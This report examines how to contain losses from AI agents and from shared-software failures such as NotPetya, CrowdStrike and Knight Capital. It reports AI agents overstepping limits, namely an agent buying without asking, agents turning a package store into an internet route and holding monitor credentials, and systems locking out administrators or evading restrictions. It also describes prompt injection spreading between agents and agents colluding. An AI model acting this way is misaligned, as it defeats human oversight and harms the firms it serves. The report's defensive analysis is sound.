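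Withholding the access an AI system needs to take an action is a more reliable safeguard than instructing it not to take that action. OpenAI had trained its Operator agent to ask before buying anything. Stix and colleagues recount that when a user told it only to find the cheapest option, it made the purchase without asking. It could not have done so without access to a means of payment.

It can be hard to foresee everything an affordance allows. OpenAI's agents, for example, turned a store of software packages into a message board and a way onto the internet. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions also make an agent less useful, so companies will be under pressure to relax them. They add that more capable systems may persuade people to grant extra access, or may find ways around the restrictions.

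### Limits, staged release and shutdown

Even an agent with narrow permissions needs limits on how much it can do with them. A spending limit puts a ceiling on one kind of loss:

maximum overspend = spending limit per day × days to containment

If a company has 100 agents that can each spend $1,000 a day, and nobody checks for three days, it can lose at most $300,000. That maximum no longer holds if the agents can create more agents with their own limits, so a limit on the whole account is safer. Spending limits don't prevent harm that involves no spending, such as deleting files, so the company also needs a limit on deletions per hour.

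Staged release limits how many customers a fault can reach. Suppose a new agent will serve 10,000 firms and has a fault that costs each of them $5,000 on the first day. Releasing it to everyone at once would cost $50 million. Releasing it to 100 firms first would reveal the fault at a cost of $500,000. A small trial may not reveal a rare fault. If a fault affects one firm in 10,000 each day, a one-day trial with 100 firms has only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it.

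Monitoring helps contain a failure sooner only if it is fast enough. If a failure doubles in size every hour and staff check every four hours, it can grow sixteenfold between checks. Leveson lists delays in measuring a system, in acting on it and in the system's response, and recommends moving control closer to the process to deal with them. For an AI agent, this could mean an automatic halt after an unusual number of deletions or payments, much as stock exchanges pause trading after a sudden fall.

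An automatic halt works best when stopping is safe. Leveson and colleagues note that a seaman on a carrier can abort a landing but not order one, and that the sky around the ship is usually empty. At busy airports, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. An agent that stops halfway through moving patient records between two hospital systems could leave some records in neither. If it keeps each original until someone has checked the copy, staff can halt it at any point without losing any records.

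A shutdown procedure also needs practice. After Three Mile Island, the NRC strengthened the requirements for plants to shut down automatically, and operators now test their emergency plans several times a year. A company that tries cancelling an agent's passwords may discover that its payroll software uses the same ones. It also learns how long the shutdown takes, which it needs to estimate the possible loss. Stix and colleagues cite a fictional scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. People eventually take the systems offline, but recovery is slow. Someone therefore needs a way to disconnect the agent that the agent cannot reach.

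### Which safeguards have worked

Air traffic control offers some of the best evidence for limiting how far an error can spread. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, restrict how aircraft are handed over from one sector to another, and keep planes far enough apart to correct a mistake before it causes a collision. Leveson and colleagues attribute the system's safety to this deliberately loose coupling between its parts, and Perrow agrees that separation rules and narrow routes loosened the coupling. The equivalent for AI agents would be separate accounts, passwords and databases, so that an error in one department cannot spread to the next.

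The evidence from nuclear power is harder to interpret. The NRC credits its reforms after 1979 with reducing the risk to the public, but it is judging its own work. The industry also changed equipment, training, inspections and emergency plans together, so it is unclear from its later record which change helped most. Inspections alone can give false comfort. According to Perrow, government inspectors declared a West Virginia chemical plant very safe shortly before a toxic release there in the 1980s, then called it an accident waiting to happen after the release.

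Perrow also objects that safeguards add parts, and every added part can fail or interact with the others. The failed safety device at Three Mile Island is one example. Leveson gives another from an experimental NASA aircraft, which had two versions of its control software in case one failed. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions. Backups can also make people overconfident. The managers who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather relied partly on a second rubber seal, but the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second.

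This objection applies to AI. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, recommend that organisations developing advanced AI use multiple layers of defence. A company might, for example, use one AI model to monitor another. If both models come from the same developer, they may share a blind spot, and the second then adds much less protection than it seems to. The monitoring system also needs access to whatever it monitors, which makes it a target, and OpenAI's agents had read credentials for one such system.

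But the objection applies mainly to duplicate components and add-on protection, which Leveson and colleagues rank among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, simplify the design or separate its parts. For example, removing an agent's permission to delete backups adds no components and protects the backups even if every monitor fails.

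## Failures that hit thousands of firms through shared software

Separating the systems inside a company does not protect it from a fault in software that thousands of other companies also use. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a computer failure on one day in 1,000, independently. About ten of them are down on a typical day. If they all rely on one program instead, and that program fails on one day in 1,000, the average number down per day is still ten. But all 10,000 are down on the same day, and none are down on the other 999. Such a program is a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops everyone who depends on it.

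A bad file usually reaches customers through an update. The vendor sends the same file to everyone, often automatically, and customers' computers accept it because it comes from a trusted source. Security and network-management programs also have deep access to the machines they run on, so a bad update can disable those machines or open them to an intruder. Refusing updates is risky too, because many fix flaws that attackers already exploit.

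### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukrainian organisations. The attackers had planted a backdoor in M.E.Doc, accounting software that firms in Ukraine used to report their taxes. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) reports that NotPetya infected most companies operating in the country, including subsidiaries of multinationals, and spread from those subsidiaries through their parent companies' networks.

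NotPetya used two tools to spread. EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had leaked in April 2017, gave it access to computers that lacked a recent Microsoft patch. Mimikatz then found administrators' passwords in memory, and these also opened patched computers, so one unpatched machine could expose a whole network. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but it was not designed to keep the decryption keys.

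After the NotPetya attack, the shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs over ten days. Its volume fell by only 20 per cent because staff handled the rest manually. The recovery depended on a backup in Ghana, according to Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018). The office's internet connection was too slow to send the backup and nobody there had a British visa, so an employee carried the hard drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to London.

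The usual figure for NotPetya's total damage is more than $10 billion, or roughly $13 billion in today's prices. WIRED's *The Untold Story of NotPetya, the Most Devastating Cyberattack in History* (2018) attributes it to a White House assessment, which former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed. Costs traceable to company reports are much smaller. Crosignani and colleagues found eight listed companies that reported a total of $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck and $400 million at FedEx. But their list leaves out Ukrainian firms, private companies, hospitals and governments. The security firm ESET estimated that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

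Crosignani and colleagues also estimated what the attack cost firms it never infected. They identified 233 customers of the eight companies and compared the customers' profits before and after the attack with those of similar firms in the same industry and country. For instance, they would compare a medical equipment maker that shipped with Maersk with one that used a different carrier. Maersk was exposed because it had a subsidiary in Ukraine, so weaknesses in its customers' security are unlikely to explain any difference in profits.

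The customers' annual operating profit fell by 1.3 percentage points of their assets relative to the comparison firms, or about a quarter of the median firm's profit. The researchers put the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies lost directly. The loss was concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers, and those with at least five suppliers in the affected industry had no fall in profits. The researchers found no significant loss among the eight companies' suppliers or among the customers of their customers.

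The fourfold multiplier is uncertain because the standard error on the 1.3-point fall is 0.6 points, so the true fall could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 2.5 points. The multiplier may also be a poor guide to a wider failure. Customers with five suppliers were safe only while the other four were working, and a fault in shared software could stop all five at once. However, many customers would then be among the firms hit directly, so multiplying the direct loss by four would count some of their losses twice.

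### SolarWinds

In 2020, hackers hid a back door in updates to Orion, a network-management program sold by the Texas company SolarWinds, to spy on its users. The US government later linked the hackers to Russia's foreign intelligence service. SolarWinds said that up to 18,000 customers had installed an affected version, but the hackers exploited the access at far fewer of them. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that had been compromised.

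The tainted SolarWinds updates went out from March 2020, about nine months before the security firm FireEye found intruders in its own network and exposed the campaign in December. The attackers wanted to read their victims' files and emails, so they had reason to keep the systems running, and business interruption was small. The clean-up costs don't include the harm from what a foreign government learned, which has no price. SolarWinds caused much less lost output than NotPetya, but it may have done more harm to American security.

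### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, a mistake by the security company CrowdStrike caused a larger outage than most attacks have. The company's Falcon program monitors customers' computers for signs of intrusion and regularly receives small files describing new threats. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that one of these files contained bad data, which a bug in the company's checking software let through. When Falcon loaded the file, it tried to read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

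CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, starting with its own computers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not apply these precautions to the small files, which had to go out quickly to be useful. It withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

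Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had. Microsoft published instructions for fixing them manually and sent hundreds of engineers to help customers. By 29 July, the number of Falcon installations online on Windows was back to about 99 per cent of its usual level, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Containment took little more than an hour, but most of the loss came from the days of recovery that followed.

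The best-known estimate of that loss, $5.4 billion, comes from *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), a press release by Parametrix, which monitors and insures cloud services. The estimate covers direct losses at the 500 largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. Only about 125 of them were affected, and they lost an average of roughly $44 million each. Healthcare lost $1.9 billion, banking $1.1 billion and the six airlines about $860 million.

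The worldwide total must have been higher, because Parametrix left out smaller companies, foreign companies and knock-on losses. Digital Watch's summary of a *Financial Times* article gives $15 billion without stating the basis. The split between companies is also uncertain. Delta's chief executive put his airline's cost at $500 million, according to Gorelick (2024) in *Fortune*. If that figure and Parametrix's total for airlines are both right, the other five airlines lost only $360 million between them.

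Insurers paid a small part of this. Parametrix estimated the insured share at 10 to 20 per cent, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, based on studies of earlier events rather than on claims. CyberCube (2024), a company that models cyber risk, estimated insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion, or 3 to 10 per cent of a year's cyber insurance premiums. The rating agency Fitch first estimated insured losses in the mid to high single-digit billions of dollars (Reuters, *Insurers to see limited hit from CrowdStrike disruption, Fitch says*, 2024). These estimates, all made within two weeks of the outage, differed more than tenfold.

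Large companies bear much of a cyber loss themselves before their insurance pays, and many have low cover relative to what an outage can cost. Wood explains in *CrowdStrike: Why did insurers get off quite lightly?* that policies also typically exclude the first four to twelve hours of an interruption, and many firms recovered from the CrowdStrike outage within that period. A year later, people in the industry described the financial effect as negligible but the event as a "close call", according to Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*. CyberCube noted that insurers model far more extreme events, and Lloyd's of London has published a scenario in which attackers disrupt payment systems.

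### Jaguar Land Rover

Thousands of firms can also lose money when only one has a software failure. In 2025, a cyberattack hit the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), whose British factories usually build about 1,000 cars a day. JLR halted production for five weeks from 1 September. At first it could not tell its suppliers how long the halt would last, and in the fourth week JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) extended the halt by another week.

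The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that classifies cyber incidents, estimated that the Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cyber attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion. It counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, and most of the loss was manufacturing output at JLR and its suppliers, as the broadcaster DW reports. JLR bore more than half of the cost, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*.

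The centre gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, excluding any ransom. According to ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack*, the figure could rise if the attack turns out to have seriously affected the systems that run factory machinery. The centre published the estimate in October 2025, about three months before it expected a full recovery.

The government guaranteed most of a £1.5 billion loan to JLR, according to teiss, a cybersecurity news site. The loan counts toward the loss only if JLR fails to repay it. The Bank of England later named the attack as one reason growth in the third quarter of 2025 was slightly weaker than expected, according to ComplexDiscovery.

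JLR's suppliers fared worse than those in the NotPetya study. That study mainly covered large, listed companies, which could sell to other customers while one customer's systems were down. A small firm that makes parts for one carmaker may have no other buyer.

| Event | Route | Reach | Duration | Cost and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Back door in tax software, then automatic spread | Companies in Ukraine and multinationals | Halts of three to four weeks at many firms | More than $10 billion in total (White House, reported by WIRED) |
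| SolarWinds, 2020 | Back door in an update | Up to 18,000 customers exposed, about 100 companies and nine agencies exploited | About nine months before discovery | Mainly stolen information |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update | 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes to withdraw, about ten days to restore 99 per cent | $5.4 billion in direct losses at large US companies (Parametrix) |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Attack on one manufacturer | More than 5,000 organisations | Five-week halt | £1.9 billion, including suppliers (Cyber Monitoring Centre) |

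### Dependence on shared AI models

Insurers worry about such events because one fault can bring claims on thousands of policies in the same week, a problem they call accumulation risk. Firms that use AI agents share more than an update server, and Trout and colleagues identify several places where losses could accumulate.

Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments. A flaw in one company's model could quickly reach every product built on it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable. The model began to flatter users and reinforce their delusions, so OpenAI withdrew the change a week later. A similar change to a model that approves invoices could lead agents at thousands of firms to approve invoices they should reject. Withdrawing an old model can also change many firms' risks at once, because their agents may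 behave differently on its replacement.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also provide about 60 per cent of the cloud computing, storage and networking that agents run on. Users reach agents through widely used applications, each with its own flaws. Researchers found a flaw that could have exposed customer data held by any firm using Salesforce's Agentforce agents.

Different models can also share a weakness. Attackers can hide instructions in the emails and web pages that an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Researchers have built injections that make an agent pass the instructions on to other agents, much as NotPetya spread between computers. Trout and colleagues stress that attacks on such shared weaknesses have so far only been demonstrated, and that none has caused a major loss.

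Agents that work correctly on their own may still cause losses when they interact. They may fail to coordinate, pursue conflicting goals or cooperate against their users' interests. In one experiment, two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it to be fake. They then agreed with each other without checking independently, and became overconfident about their system's safety. If thousands of purchasing agents treated one another's orders as evidence of a shortage, they could create the shortage by ordering more.

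Several things reduce these risks. Each model company runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider ready. The technology also changes so fast that developers rebuild much of it every few months, which removes old flaws before they accumulate. The major providers have quickly patched flaws that researchers found in their models.

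These protections have limits. A backup helps when a model stops responding, but it cannot recall payments that a faulty model has already made. It may also lack capacity, because if three providers of equal size share the work and one fails, the other two must each handle 50 per cent more. Trout and colleagues say that model companies are not yet as reliable as the big cloud companies. Frequent rebuilding can also introduce new flaws, and CrowdStrike's outage began with a routine update.

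Nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same models, clouds and tools. Insurers mostly manage the risk by refusing to cover large failures at model companies and by limiting policies to tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues want insurers to fund better protection, including automatic rerouting between providers and circuit breakers that slow agents at many firms at once.

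### A formula for interruption losses

A simple formula gives the approximate direct loss when shared software fails:

loss = firms hit × (daily output per firm × share interrupted × days + repair cost per firm)

Suppose a failure interrupts 40 per cent of output for three days at 50,000 firms that each produce $200,000 of output a day, and each firm spends $50,000 on repairs. These figures are illustrative. Each firm loses $240,000 of output, so the total loss, including repairs, is $14.5 billion. Each extra day adds $4 billion, so a ten-day interruption would bring the total to $42.5 billion. Trout and colleagues expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, so the ten-day loss could be too large for them if all of it were insured.

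The number of firms hit is hard to predict. CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 business customers, according to Fortune (2024), so the example assumes a failure that affects about twice that many. A widely used AI model might reach more firms, but some would use it only to draft emails and could carry on without it.

The share interrupted and the number of days are the least certain inputs, even after the event. Parametrix estimated that the six airlines lost $860 million, or about 1.7 days of revenue. It estimated that the affected manufacturers lost $6 million each, or about two hours of revenue if they were of average size. Relative to revenue, the same faulty file therefore cost airlines about twenty times as much as manufacturers. Firms can also keep operating by doing some work manually. If the firms in the example kept 80 per cent of their output, as Maersk did with its volume, a ten-day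 failure would cost $22.5 billion instead of $42.5 billion.

Repair costs are somewhat easier to estimate, because companies can add up invoices and staff hours. After NotPetya, repairs made up about a quarter of the $92 million cost at the software company Nuance and nearly half of the $180 million at the food company Mondelez. In the three-day example, repairs are only 17 per cent of the cost, so the $50,000 assumed for them may be too low for a destructive attack.

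The formula can also overstate the loss, because some sales are delayed rather than lost. The skincare company Beiersdorf said that NotPetya had moved €35 million of sales from one quarter to the next. Output also includes materials bought from other firms, so if a baker and its flour mill both close, adding their full output counts the flour twice. But the formula can understate the loss too, because it leaves out losses at firms that the failure does not hit directly. In the NotPetya study, those losses exceeded the direct ones.

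### What an AI agent changes

NotPetya and the CrowdStrike file both spread without any AI, faster than people could respond. An AI agent would add little speed to the spread. It could help more with work that has usually needed skilled people, such as finding a new weakness or deciding what to do inside an unfamiliar network.

NotPetya used leaked American code to break into Windows. Trout and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. They also describe an agent that took two hours to gain read and write access to a database behind Lilli, an internal AI platform with more than 40,000 users at the consulting firm McKinsey. A skilled person might have done the same, but an attacker can run many copies of an agent at once.

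An agent that adapts its methods could hit more firms, because other methods might work on networks that resisted the few NotPetya used. But each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

An autonomous AI system may change the cost per target more than any other part of these attacks. The SolarWinds attackers exploited only about one in 170 of the roughly 18,000 organisations they could have entered. Spies have reason to limit their attacks, but labour was probably a limit too. If each intrusion took an expert two weeks, attacking all 18,000 would take almost 700 years of work and cost $180 million at an assumed $5,000 a week. If an AI agent could do each one for $100 of computing, the total would be $1.8 million. These prices are invented, but a large fall in cost would make it worthwhile to attack small firms that experts would have ignored.

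A computer wiped by an AI agent can be rebuilt as quickly as one wiped by ordinary malware, and the agent cannot delete backups it has no access to. A case study of Maersk by Columbia University's school of public affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2022) stresses the importance of a recovery plan and of dividing a network into separate parts. The advertising company WPP lost only about $15 million to NotPetya, partly because its systems were not fully integrated. Both precautions would work against an agent if the parts of the network had separate passwords. If they shared an administrator's password, an agent that had it could log in to all of them.

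Patches also still work, but only once customers install them. Microsoft had fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited before NotPetya appeared, yet many firms had not updated, reportedly because they feared an update would interfere with their other software. The CrowdStrike outage made that fear look reasonable. Vendors can reduce the risk by releasing updates in stages, as CrowdStrike promised to do after the outage. If it had sent the faulty file to 1 per cent of the affected computers first and stopped there, 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged releases delay the update for everyone else, which matters more if attackers' agents can exploit a newly announced flaw within hours.

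Defenders can also use AI. A vendor can run a model like Mythos on its own code before release, while an attacker often lacks the source code. According to Trout and colleagues, security researchers have so far found most of the documented flaws in AI agents before anyone exploited them on a large scale. Automated defences have also stopped an agent's attack, when PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour. But these defences need money and staff, and a small vendor can be as dangerous a point of entry as a large one if thousands of companies must use its software, as with M.E.Doc.

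## Losses in automated financial markets

A faulty trading program can lose money faster than most software, because each mistaken order can become a binding trade within a fraction of a second. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital permanently lost more than $460 million this way in about 45 minutes. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US shares lost roughly $1 trillion in value but regained most of it the same afternoon, so that figure is not a measure of the damage.

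### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight used an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to Power Peg, an old function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the router. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop trading once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not retest Power Peg without it.

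In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had activated Power Peg. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled orders correctly, but the eighth kept trading after customers' orders were complete.

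Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen gave no automatic warning. Technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They then removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

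Knight's trading system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, which it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, or about $650 million in today's prices, and later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

The two positions together grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute. At that pace, an automatic stop at $2 million would have taken effect within a second. Knight lost about 7 per cent of the value of its positions; the same rate of loss on $2 million would have been about $140,000.

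Knight's trades were binding, so its loss was permanent, but much of the $460 million went to the people and firms on the other side of those trades. The economy as a whole therefore lost less than Knight did. Knight's orders also gave some investors worse prices and others better ones. By contrast, when a cyberattack stops production at a car factory, nobody receives the cars it would have made.

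### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

Bad economic news from Europe had already made investors nervous on the day of the Flash Crash. Share indices were down more than 4 per cent by the afternoon, according to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell over $4 billion worth of futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies, in the form of 75,000 E-Mini contracts. The program sold faster when others traded more, regardless of the price.

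Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official report's figures for the next 13 minutes. The program sold about 35,000 contracts. Investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold 80,000 in all, while those who wanted to increase them bought only 50,000. Fast trading firms passed the same contracts back and forth, which raised trading volume without adding lasting buyers. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27, the price fell by more than 5 per cent.

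At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to rise, although the selling program ran until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Buyers for individual shares then became scarce, and some shares traded for as little as a penny before prices recovered.

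In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that the program was not the only cause, because sellers were already struggling to find buyers before it started.

On the day of the 2010 flash crash, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and closed down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). It closed roughly where it had been before the plunge, so someone who held shares all afternoon lost almost nothing from the crash itself.

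The losers were mainly those who sold near the bottom. If investors sold $50 billion of shares during the plunge at prices averaging 5 per cent too low, they would have lost $2.5 billion, or 0.25 per cent of $1 trillion, and the buyers would have gained the same amount. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, but other sales at poor prices stood. The crash also shook investors' confidence, which could have caused further losses, though not of $1 trillion.

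### How one sale leads to the next

A price fall can become much larger when investors have bought with borrowed money. Lenders usually limit how much investors can borrow relative to their own money. When prices fall, the losses come out of the investors' own money first, so they must sell to get back within the limit. Those sales lower prices again and force more sales. Some buyers may also stop buying as prices drop, so each sale moves the price further.

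Suppose a fund owns $1 billion of bonds, bought with $100 million of its own money and $900 million of loans. Its lenders allow it to hold bonds worth at most ten times its own money. A 2 per cent fall in the price costs the fund $20 million, leaving it with $80 million of its own. It may now hold only $800 million of bonds, so it must sell $180 million worth. The table compares a market in which every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1 per cent with one that has fewer buyers, in which the same sales lower it by 2 per cent.

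| | Buyers stay | Buyers step back |
|---|---|---|
| Initial price fall | 2% | 2% |
| First forced sale | $180 million | $180 million |
| Further price fall | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| Second forced sale | $130 million | $259 million |
| Further price fall | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Total price fall once forced sales end | 6.4% | 17% |
| Fund's own money left | $49 million | under $10 million |

Doubling the effect of each sale on prices nearly triples the total fall. In the Flash Crash, prices fell more because buyers withdrew than because borrowers were forced to sell, and prices recovered once buyers came back. If a fall lasts, funds and banks may fail, and firms that depend on them for credit may cut investment and jobs.

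The market for British government bonds, known as gilts, has the conditions for such a spiral. In November 2025 hedge funds had borrowed to make nearly £100 billion ($132 billion) of bets on gilts, according to The Financial Express. A small number of funds made most of these bets and had to renew their loans very often. The Bank of England warned that the funds might have to sell their gilts quickly if lenders stopped renewing the loans.

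### What AI agents could add

Funds that use similar AI models might all decide to sell at the same time. Ten funds like the one in the example would then try to sell $1.8 billion at once, whereas funds using different methods might have bought from one another. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that trading agents reacting in unison could amplify market swings and might require new rules, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*. In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that agents might also collude, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

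Trading agents that share a model would not necessarily make a crash worse. If they all judged that a price had fallen too far, they might buy together and end the fall. The outcome also depends on each agent's instructions, data and borrowing limits, so two copies of one model would behave differently if one managed a pension fund and the other had to repay a loan that day.

In Project Logos, the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, are studying AI agents by putting them in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Breeden described the Bank of England's simulation work as a search for the conditions under which agents start to herd, and said it could explore whether different goals would make them less likely to do so (*Response to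 TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). A simulation can repeat the same shock with different mixes of agents, which is impossible in a real market. But its results depend on how realistically it represents borrowing, trading rules and human investors.

Agents could also speed up a bank run. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can pay out only part of them at once. If it can pay out 20 per cent and customers withdraw 2 per cent an hour, it has ten hours to find more money. If customers' agents all look for the safest account and move 20 per cent within an hour, it has at most one hour. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee's November 2026 assessment warned that agents could speed up the movement of deposits in this way even if each one worked as intended. Some institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

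Payment errors could resemble Knight's loss on a smaller scale. Suppose an agent pays 2,000 suppliers $10,000 each, receives no confirmation because of a network fault, and pays them all again. The company is short $20 million until the suppliers return the money, and honest ones will return most of it. If a fraudster tricks the agent into changing a supplier's bank details, the fraudster will keep whatever is sent to the new account. The committee noted that it is still unclear who is liable and who compensates the victims when an agent's transaction goes wrong.

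So far, few financial firms give agents much freedom. In a survey published by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in October 2026, 80 per cent of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support human decisions, about 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. The committee considers that firms make limited use of agents in the most critical financial functions. The survey percentages are shares of firms, however, and a single large firm could move a market, as Knight did.

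### The call for AI stress tests

A stress test estimates how financial firms would cope with a hypothetical shock. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run such tests for AI, and accused regulators of a "wait and see" approach, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). The committee also wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would give financial regulators powers to investigate them and enforce rules on them.

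Breeden rejected the "wait and see" charge in her reply of 1 April. She agreed that stress tests were useful and said the Bank was analysing a range of AI scenarios and adding AI to its tests of firms' cyber defences. The government had not yet designated any critical third parties but was gathering evidence. Most of this work prepares for stress tests, and little of it tests firms against a market shock set off by AI agents.

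Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that in October the Bank was considering AI turmoil as the subject of its next system-wide exercise but had not decided. A system-wide exercise suits this danger better than separate tests because ten firms tested separately could each plan to raise cash by selling gilts to the others, while a joint test would reveal that there were no buyers.

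The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, has drawn up 12 practices for the responsible use of AI. They cover management oversight, testing and incident handling, according to Business Quarter. Such practices could prevent another failure like Knight Capital's. They would do less to prevent herding, because a firm can test its own agent thoroughly without knowing how its competitors' agents will react.

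### Halts, capital and emergency loans

The five-second pause in 2010 is good evidence that a trading halt can bring buyers back. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange that paused trading, credits the pause with starting the recovery. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the timing supports it. The trouble in individual shares shows the weakness of halting only one market, and CME urged regulators to adopt uniform limits across related markets. A halt also works only if buyers are willing to return. If funds still have loans to repay, forced sales may resume when the market reopens.

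Knight needed automatic limits on its own orders. Halting the whole market would have been a clumsy remedy, because the fault lay in Knight's own router. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already required such limits. Knight reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 it had also lost nearly $7.5 million when a system traded on leftover test data. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could send mistaken orders.

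Capital rules limit how much a bank can borrow relative to its owners' money, which makes forced sales smaller. In the example, if the fund could hold only five times its own money, prices in the market without enough buyers would fall by a total of about 6.5 per cent instead of 17. However, the rules may also lead banks to lend less in normal times. *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (Saker-Clark, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Bank of England proposed to lower the requirement for large, domestically focused banks by about 0.2 percentage points. The change is small, and limits on banks restrain hedge funds only indirectly. The Bank plans to consult in early 2027 on separate reforms of the gilt market, as The Straits Times reports in *AI valuations could see 'sharper correction', Bank of England warns*.

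A central bank can also lend cash against bonds or other assets, so that a sound bank does not have to sell them at a low price. The loan is not a loss if the bank repays it. Such lending can relieve a shortage of cash, but it cannot restore money that a firm has already lost, as Knight had. The central bank also needs time to check what the borrower owns and what it is worth. It might complete those checks during a ten-hour run, but it would need to have completed them before a one-hour run began.

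## Losses from power cuts and other infrastructure failures

A power grid can't pause the way a stock exchange can when it stops trading for five seconds while buyers return. Grids can store only a little of the electricity they carry, so generators have to produce the rest at the moment customers use it. When supply and demand differ too much, equipment disconnects automatically within seconds to avoid damage. Each disconnection can overload other equipment, so a fault in one district can black out a region.

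### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a local problem in Ohio grew into a blackout that cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, traces the sequence of events.

Electricity flows along every available path between generators and customers. When one line fails, its load moves at once to the others, which heat up, stretch and sag. Operators are therefore supposed to keep enough spare capacity for the grid to survive the loss of any one line or generator, and to do that they must know which ones are already out of service.

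Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy stalled. A backup server took over the stalled program at 2:41 and failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server at 3:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but they did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still not working. The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. When a neighbouring company phoned about a line that had briefly failed, the operators dismissed the call because their own system showed nothing.

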